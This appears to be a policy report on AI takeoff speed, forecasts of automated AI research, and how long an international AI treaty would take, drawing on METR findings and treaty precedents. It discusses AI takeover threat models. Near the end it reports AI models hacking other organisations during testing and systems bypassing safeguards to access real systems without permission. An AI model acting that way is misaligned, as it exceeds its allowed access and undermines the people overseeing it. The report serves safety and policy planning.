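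METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found persuasive. When METR surveyed staff, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The models were improving only about twice as fast, so self-reported productivity is a poor guide to the pace of progress. This also weakens the uplift method, which relies partly on such surveys.

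The report surprised people who had followed the subject closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

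These forecasters know the subject well, but their new date depends heavily on one report about one company. They also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is better supported than the forecast for 2027, which requires the speed-up to keep growing. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be short but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting after ignoring months of similar statements from the companies. Christiano, who had expected economic growth to give warning before a point of no return, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

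### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The forecasts below run from 2027 to 2050, but they are not all about the same thing.

| Forecast | What would arrive | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, July 2026, on 80,000 Hours | Full automation of AI research | Median of end-2028 | None given |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
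| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from nearly 2,000 contributors. In 2020, its community put AGI roughly 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which is also the source of the other Metaculus figures here.

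The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. An AI system could automate AI research and still miss this definition, for instance by being poor at legal work or costing ten times as much as a human researcher. So AI research could be fully automated in 2028 and AGI, as defined for the panel, could still arrive much later. In that case, the panel's date would be much too late a deadline for a treaty meant to stop AI from accelerating its own development.

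Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is at least as demanding as the panel's definition, apart from the limit on cost, yet they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A cost limit can hardly account for two decades, so most of the difference must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Timing may explain a little of it, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's forecast also assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. Without that assumption, its median would be later than 2050, which would widen the gap.

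Some forecasts give no definition to compare. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its predictions each year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year. But Lee points out that nobody will be able to grade the AGI prediction fairly. NDTV quotes Turner as saying that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, and notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for it. A planner can treat such statements as signs of what informed people fear, but cannot calculate a deadline by subtracting a lead time from them.

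The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its definitions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention. This is the right condition for setting a treaty deadline, because a forecast that assumed some government restraint would give a later date, which governments might then use as a reason not to act.

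### Why the median is not enough

A government that plans for the median forecast date accepts a 50% risk that the capability will arrive sooner. On Metaculus's figures, the median is 2033, and planning for 2029 still carries a 25% risk. A government that would tolerate only a 10% risk needs a date earlier than 2029. It should ask forecasters for that date directly, because two forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of early arrival.

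Forecasts of AI milestones are also skewed, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, with the late possibilities spread over many more years than the early ones. The August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder by Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, is an example. The model gave a 70% chance of it arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems that nobody had thought of. That left a 20% chance spread over all the years after 2034. A government that wants to keep the risk of being late to one in ten doesn't need to know whether that 20% falls in 2036 or 2070.

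The probability of a very early arrival is hard to estimate and harder to check. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2027 and nothing happens that year, the forecast may still have been right. But unlikely outcomes do occur. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his team, had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed, by Mowshowitz's account. That is a reason to give early arrival somewhat more probability than forecasters do, at least while their forecasts still shift by years within a few months.

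Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than crucial events in 2027 would leave, or if it fails when those events come later. A treaty would therefore need to be ready for dangerous capabilities arriving in 2027 or 2028, but not expire soon afterwards if they haven't arrived.

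## How does takeoff speed move the deadline?

Takeoff speed affects the deadline through warning time, the interval between a sign of danger that governments accept and the point of no return. Suppose a treaty has a lead time of four years and the point of no return comes at the end of takeoff. If takeoff lasts 18 months, states have to start negotiating two and a half years before it begins. If it lasts five years, they can wait for it to begin and still have a year to spare.

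### The condition for acceleration

Takeoff could be fast because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next systems. But developers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the added difficulty of the next one slows it down. Otherwise companies have to keep adding researchers and chips to maintain the pace.

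*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers can measure. If efficiency doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Acceleration is self-sustaining when a 1% rise in efficiency makes efficiency improve more than 1% faster, with no extra people or chips. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the response is well below 1%. AI could be different because companies can use the product to do the research.

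The condition then comes down to three factors:

**return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1**

The first factor is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They put the third factor at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than the older model did.

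Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overestimate the speed-up and because research also needs compute, which faster engineers do not supply.

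The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at frontier scale, and estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

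| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. The available figures aren't enough to tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

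### What happens after automation

Other models start from the point where AI does the research by itself, and they produce more dramatic results. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that feedback loops could then overcome diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, the model reaches a singularity (infinite growth) within six years.

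The six-year figure is not a forecast, because nothing real grows infinitely. But the result shows that a loop too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough after automation. This is compatible with the 9% estimate, which covers a period when people still directed the research. The economist Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops that could drive a takeoff. The classic one is AI improving AI software. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower, since higher output first has to pay for more chips and data. So a fast takeoff would probably come from software, which developers can improve without waiting for new factories.

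Bottlenecks could also slow the software loop. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual method of predicting an explosion, which is to check whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. A million AI researchers working at once may achieve less than this method predicts, because some work has to wait for earlier results. They would also need chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and nearly all the rest went into experiments.

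Acceleration could also come in spurts. Suppose that two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. A government that saw progress slow after a spurt might wrongly conclude that takeoff had ended.

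### Evidence that the loop is getting stronger

The evidence that the loop is strengthening is better than the evidence that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic compared decisions its models made during AI research with those its human researchers made. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The company's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

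Cunningham and colleagues report that, on benchmarks, models generally outperform people who have between eight and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Models may therefore speed up the search for new designs much less than the parts of research where a computer can check the answer, such as making a model cheaper to run.

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast. This is stronger evidence than any of the above because it measures progress directly. But a single large boost from AI would produce the same result, and progress would then continue at the new speed without accelerating further.

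Staff surveys suggest the boost may still be growing. Anthropic's employees estimated their productivity gain at 4x in spring 2026 and at about 12x in METR's later survey. This threefold rise would meet the 15% threshold if the models they rated were at most about seven index points apart. But the surveys may not be comparable, and self-reports are weak evidence.

Visible acceleration could also be an unreliable warning. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up, and it can move quickly without being self-amplifying. When companies share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single company is, so an inspector who studied only one laboratory could miss it.

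Cunningham and colleagues point out that economic statistics might not give a warning either, because AI could improve faster and faster at narrow, easily checked tasks, including designing algorithms, without getting much better at most other work. AI would then also take longer to become dangerous in ways that need broad skills, unless a breakthrough in the narrow work spread to everything else.

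Governments could get earlier warning by measuring the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. These figures would help show how much research had sped up, which Anthropic's chart of AI's share of the work does not.

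### How little time is left at the halfway point

Gan's model illustrates how late a government might notice an accelerating takeoff. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. The pace of progress equals research productivity times research capacity. Productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones because better models help more with research. Capacity doubles every year as companies install more chips. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start.

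In this scenario, capability passes the halfway mark at about month 15. A government that acts then has about three months before AI surpasses human scientists. At the halfway mark, the same compute produces only about three times as much progress as it did at the start, so some officials might still doubt that anything unusual is happening.

The scenario assumes the 18 months. Gan took the figure from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives it "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about takeoff speed. The project's published forecasts for this period have medians of nine to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even these forecasters give some probability to a takeoff that lasts a decade.

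In Gan's model, a longer takeoff adds little time after halfway. The table applies his equation to takeoffs of different lengths. The last column changes one assumption by holding research capacity constant.

| Length of takeoff | Halfway point | Time left after halfway | Time left if research capacity did not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Month 7 | 1.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 18 months | Month 15 | 2.9 months | 4.3 months |
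| 36 months | Month 32 | 4.1 months | 8.6 months |
| 10 years | Month 115 | 4.8 months | 29 months |

If capacity doubles every year, less than five months remain after the halfway point, however long the takeoff is, because nearly all the extra time in a longer takeoff comes at the start. If capacity stayed constant, the time left would grow in proportion to the takeoff's length. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, which the bottlenecks above could change. But they suggest that a slow takeoff would mainly help governments that respond to its early stages.

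Three months would also be too short for the technical work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would probably take more than a year to learn how to make a superintelligent system share human values. Developers may have to restart training several times with a different design. He thinks even a decade might be too short for human researchers alone, though large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

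### A slow takeoff may start sooner

Suppose AI surpasses human scientists at the end of 2031 and this is the point of no return. With a lead time of four years and no safety margin, talks have to start by the end of 2027. If takeoff lasts 18 months, it begins in mid-2030, so a government that waited until then to start talks would be two and a half years late. An agreement would have to be nearly finished before AI had automated its own engineering.

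If takeoff lasts four years, it begins at the end of 2027, when the talks have to start. States could then start talks in response to takeoff, but only if they acted immediately. On Gan's curve, the first three years of a four-year takeoff cover less than a quarter of the capability index. A government that spent those years waiting for clearer proof would have one year left to do work that takes four.

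The slow takeoff in this example also starts two and a half years earlier than the fast one. If negotiators treat the start of self-feeding research as their deadline, the slow takeoff gives them that much less time. This deadline may be overcautious, but nobody is likely to know at the start that the loop will be slow.

An early takeoff may be slower because it begins with less compute. Kokotajlo thinks countries resuming a race after an agreement collapsed might have ten or even 100 times as much compute. In Gan's model, starting with ten times the compute shortens an 18-month takeoff to about eight months, and starting with 100 times shortens it to about three. So if dangerous capabilities arrive later, states would have more years to prepare but possibly less warning once takeoff began. A government that expects these capabilities in the 2040s can't assume it will have time to react.

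A slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to reach the frontier. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage because it makes a decisive lead less likely, but it also makes negotiation harder. Two governments might be able to settle terms if all the leading developers were on their soil, but several years later they might have to get half a dozen others to agree and place inspectors in each country. The lead time needed for an agreement could therefore grow during takeoff and offset some of the extra warning.

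A fast takeoff could leave fewer parties to persuade, but it could also make them less willing to agree. Cunningham and colleagues point out that under rapid acceleration, a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. The leading country might then see little reason to sign an agreement, and its rivals might hesitate to accept a freeze that left them far behind. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach before takeoff, while neither side knows who will gain most from it.

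### Slowing takeoff while talks continue

A government can slow takeoff by regulating AI companies. AI Futures Project proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and try to extend the rules to other countries later. It believes the government could already require a slowdown at short notice, although preparation would make the rules more effective.

One possible rule would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving little for making models more capable. Another would let them do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Most of the delay from the compute rule comes while AI is still relatively weak. The nine-month rule slows progress more at high levels of capability, where AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable, partly because better AI systems could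 help with safety research.

Gan's simulations suggest that slowing down late can be dangerous if a rival keeps racing. With both countries at full speed, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader uses only older models for research, the chance rises to 87%, because the rival draws closer just when AI is most dangerous. A rule that allots 5% of compute to research and 25% to safety lowers it to 41%. Gan does not offer these figures as estimates of real risk, and the simulations assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the rival's programme remains dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe under the compute rule is 86%.

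The two analyses are compatible if the measures come in the right order. A country acting alone could limit research compute early in takeoff to gain time for negotiation. It would be safer to impose the heavier restrictions on the late stages only after its rival had agreed to them too.

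## How long does it take to negotiate an agreement and bring it into force?

Treaties on dangerous technologies have taken between three months and 17 years to go from first formal talks to entry into force. A planner therefore has to decide which of these treaties an AI agreement would resemble, and allow for the possibility that talks never produce an agreement.

The table gives ten precedents, fastest first. The intervals count calendar months, so each could be off by a few weeks.

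| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Talks to signing | Signing to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Jul 1986 | Sep 1986 | Oct 1986 | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear arsenals) | Apr 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 1 year | 10 months | 1 year 10 months |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy ozone) | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 4 months | 2 years 1 month |
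| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban (nuclear tests except underground) | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 4 years 10 months | 2 months | 5 years |
| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 6 years 1 month | 6 months | 6 years 7 months |
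| Vienna Convention (framework for protecting ozone) | Jan 1982 | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 6 months | 6 years 8 months |
| START (US and Soviet nuclear arsenals) | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 5 months | 12 years 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months | 17 years 1 month |
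| Comprehensive Test Ban (all nuclear tests) | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not in force | 2 years 8 months | Over 30 years so far | None |

The nine agreements in force took a median of five years. The earlier worked example allowed three years, with two to negotiate and one to ratify. Only the first three agreements in the table were that quick. New START and the Montreal Protocol each built on an earlier treaty, and the nuclear accident convention mainly requires states to report accidents. A first treaty limiting AI development would have neither advantage, so three years looks optimistic.

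The date when talks began is partly a matter of judgement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva in 1958 but failed to agree for years. They then agreed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in Moscow in July 1963. The treaty took five years to enter into force if the count starts in Geneva, but three months if it starts in Moscow. An earlier starting point lengthens the count for the Montreal Protocol, which took seven years from the first negotiations on the Vienna Convention.

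Much larger samples, such as the World Treaty Index and the International Environmental Agreements Database, list thousands of agreements with their dates of signature and often of entry into force. They are useful for estimating how long ratification takes, but less useful for negotiation, because they were not designed to record when talks began and most of the agreements concern much more routine matters than limits on a strategic technology.

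### Why some agreements were quick

The Moscow talks succeeded so quickly partly because the negotiators left out the hardest question, which was how to police a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The two countries and Britain banned all other nuclear tests, which each side could already detect with its own equipment. The negotiators also had a text to work from, because the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban the year before. The US Senate approved the treaty seven weeks after signature. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

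New START had only two parties, and both had experience of inspections under the first START treaty. They also had a deadline, because the first treaty expired in December 2009, but they didn't sign New START until four months later.

The INF Treaty also had two parties but took more than six years, mostly because of politics. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. After talks resumed in 1985, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, refused to agree on the missiles without limits on American missile defence. He dropped this condition in February 1987, and the two sides signed within ten months.

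In both the test ban and INF talks, leaders took much longer to come to want a deal than negotiators took to write the final text. More diplomats would not have shortened the wait by much. But governments can draft an agreement and work out how to verify compliance before leaders are ready for a deal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow for reasons that may also apply to AI. About 40 states negotiated it by consensus. Many of the relevant chemicals have ordinary uses, so inspectors needed access to private factories, and companies worried about their trade secrets. Inspectors for an AI agreement would similarly need access to data centres and laboratories, most of which belong to companies.

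A long-lasting agreement may also be harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the longer a deal will bind the parties, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit long-range missiles, for instance, was an interim one lasting five years. A short, renewable AI agreement would probably be easier to reach than a permanent one, though it could expire just before dangerous capabilities arrived.

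Negotiators can also shorten or lengthen the wait by years through the clause on entry into force. The nuclear accident convention needed the consent of only three states. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. Either country alone is enough to keep the treaty from taking effect.

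An AI treaty could adapt the Montreal rule and enter into force once states with a certain share of the world's AI compute had ratified it. The share would have to be high enough to require ratification by both the United States and China. Smaller countries could join later without delaying the start.

Some of the work can also begin before a treaty is in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, but its preparatory organisation has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. An AI agreement could set up a similar organisation at signature to prepare the checks while countries ratify the agreement.

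### What a shock can and can't speed up

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 led to a binding convention in five months. The Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about the accident, and the new convention required states to report any accident whose radiation might cross a border. Governments could build on existing guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the convention did not require them to close any reactors.

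Even after one of the worst industrial accidents in history, states quickly accepted only a duty to share information. Rules on reactor safety took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. Under the convention, each country regulates its own nuclear power stations and submits reports for other countries to review.

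After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the next June and signed the Partial Test Ban in August. The ozone hole's effect on negotiations is less clear. Scientists announced the hole in May 1985, two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, and it added to public concern. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates in the Montreal talks set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause.

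A shock can also end negotiations. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a Paris summit meant to help the test-ban talks fell apart. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear missiles and bombers, and the Senate never voted. Cuba and Chernobyl frightened both sides about the same danger, whereas the U-2 flight and Afghanistan made one side angry with the other. An AI accident inside a company might therefore help a negotiation, while a cyberattack by one country's AI agents on the other's power grid could end it.

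The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident inside a company. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. In September, the leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* cited recent cases of AI systems bypassing safeguards and accessing real systems without permission. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, reports of such abilities prompted Finland and Norway to start the initiative.

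The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. But they do not ask anyone to slow down, and Hindustan Times points out that the Call leaves the thresholds for international action to later negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and the first thematic brief from the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, according to El Balad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة*.

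Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined an initiative by French President Emmanuel Macron and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the initiative lacks effective enforcement.

The Hugging Face breach probably helped to bring about the Call, and it gave the United States and China a reason to discuss reporting incidents, but it has not produced anything binding. Five months after Chernobyl, states had a convention ready to sign. The same point after the breach falls in mid-December 2026, and no comparable text is public. The breach killed no one and was a much milder shock than Chernobyl, which spread radiation over other countries.

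### The talks that failed

A table of treaties makes diplomacy look faster than it is because it omits most failed negotiations, which produce no treaty. The best-known failure was the first attempt to control nuclear weapons.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy the weapons, then work out controls.

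The commission approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, ending the monopoly that the United States had offered to give up under the plan.

Rivals in AI could easily have the same argument about who goes first. The country in the lead would want checks in place before it gave up its advantage. The country behind would worry about opening its laboratories to inspectors and then finding that the leader had kept its best systems. Each side would therefore need to give up something at every stage, which would make the text longer and harder to negotiate.

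Two later efforts failed, as the Baruch Plan had. SALT II never entered into force, although the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits for several years. Talks on inspections for the treaty against biological weapons began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The median rises from five years to six years and eight months if we add these three failures and the Comprehensive Test Ban to the nine successes and count all four as taking longer than any of the nine.

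Four of those 13 negotiations (about 31%) never produced a treaty in force. This isn't a reliable failure rate, because the 13 are well-known cases, not a random sample. Many lesser-known attempts are missing, including ideas that never reached formal talks.

The possibility of failure also limits how far an early start can reduce the risk of being late. If, for example, 30% of attempts fail however much time they have, a government that relies on a single treaty negotiation faces at least a 30% risk of having no agreement when it needs one. A government that tolerates a risk of only 10% would also need another route that could succeed if the treaty failed, such as national controls or a narrower agreement.

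### Three routes for an AI agreement

The fastest route is a bilateral executive agreement, which a US president can conclude without a Senate vote. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on preventing dangerous encounters between their navies in October 1971. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, and it entered into force on signature. The 1963 hotline agreement also took effect on signature, and the hotline was working ten weeks later.

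A later president can undo an executive agreement just as quickly. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and he and Xi Jinping jointly announced in September 2016 that their countries had joined. The agreement took effect two months later. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave.

A president may also need Congress for anything stronger than an incident channel. Under a 1961 law, the United States can accept militarily significant limits on its armed forces or weapons only through a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could argue about whether that applies to limits on commercial data centres. Richard Nixon used an act of Congress rather than a treaty for the 1972 interim agreement on missiles, which both houses approved by ordinary majorities. The agreement entered into force almost three years after talks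 began.

In the second route, states first agree to a framework convention with general duties, such as sharing research and meeting regularly, and later add specific limits in a protocol. The Vienna Convention set only general duties, but it gave governments a forum to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol also has a quick way to tighten its limits. If the parties can't agree unanimously on stricter limits for a chemical already covered, they can adopt them by a qualified majority vote. The decision normally binds every party six months after they receive notice, with no new ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold when algorithms improve. Otherwise, each change would need an amendment, and the first amendment to the Montreal Protocol took more than two years to enter into force.

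Climate diplomacy shows how the same route can go wrong. Governments began negotiating a framework convention in 1991 and signed it in 1992. They adopted specific limits in the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005. Ozone-destroying chemicals were much easier to replace than fossil fuels because a small number of companies made them and were developing substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but nobody has a substitute for the most capable models.

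A full multilateral treaty puts the limits, the inspections and the organisation that runs them into one text. It can cover more countries, leaving developers fewer places to move to, but countries have to settle every issue before any limit applies. The Council of Europe negotiated a framework convention on AI in about two years, from 2022 to 2024. That convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, allows states to exempt national security, and has no inspectors and no limits on training. Its speed is therefore poor evidence of how long a treaty with training limits and inspections would take.

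| Route | Time from first talks to force in past cases | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral executive agreement | 7 months (Incidents at Sea) to 2 years 11 months (interim missile agreement, with a vote in Congress) | The next president can leave, and firm limits may need Congress |
| Bilateral treaty | 1 year 10 months (New START) to 12 years 6 months (START) | It needs two thirds of the Senate and leaves out other countries |
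| Framework, then protocol | 7 years (ozone) to 14 years (climate) | No limits apply until the protocol is in force |
| Full multilateral treaty | 4 years 7 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) to 17 years 1 month (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Slow negotiation and ratification |

Governments can combine the routes. The United States and China could begin with an executive agreement on incidents and testing, negotiate limits between themselves, and then open the text to others. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and other governments amended the text before it opened for signature less than a year later. Combining the routes would probably save time, though countries that had no part in the first draft might resent it.

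### Where US–Chinese talks stand

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the dialogue. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to the incident channel and a further round of dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) dated that round to November.

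A US-China channel for AI incidents could be useful. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But the governments first have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify.

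VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say in a speech on 10 November whether the channel was working. On 19 November Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the governments were still expected to settle the details in the following days. By then about eight weeks had passed since the summit. That is not a long delay, because even the 1963 hotline took ten weeks to start working, and its purpose was simpler. It only connected two capitals and left the leaders to decide when to use it.

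People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three subjects for the November talks. The first is a shared classification of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second is rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for failing to report. The third is a wider discussion that more countries can join. An agreement on incident reporting would look much like the convention that followed Chernobyl, and governments could plausibly conclude it within months.

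Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

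Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not specific limits on military systems. It compares the agreement with one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations but is much vaguer. Human involvement might mean that a commander approves every strike or only the whole campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

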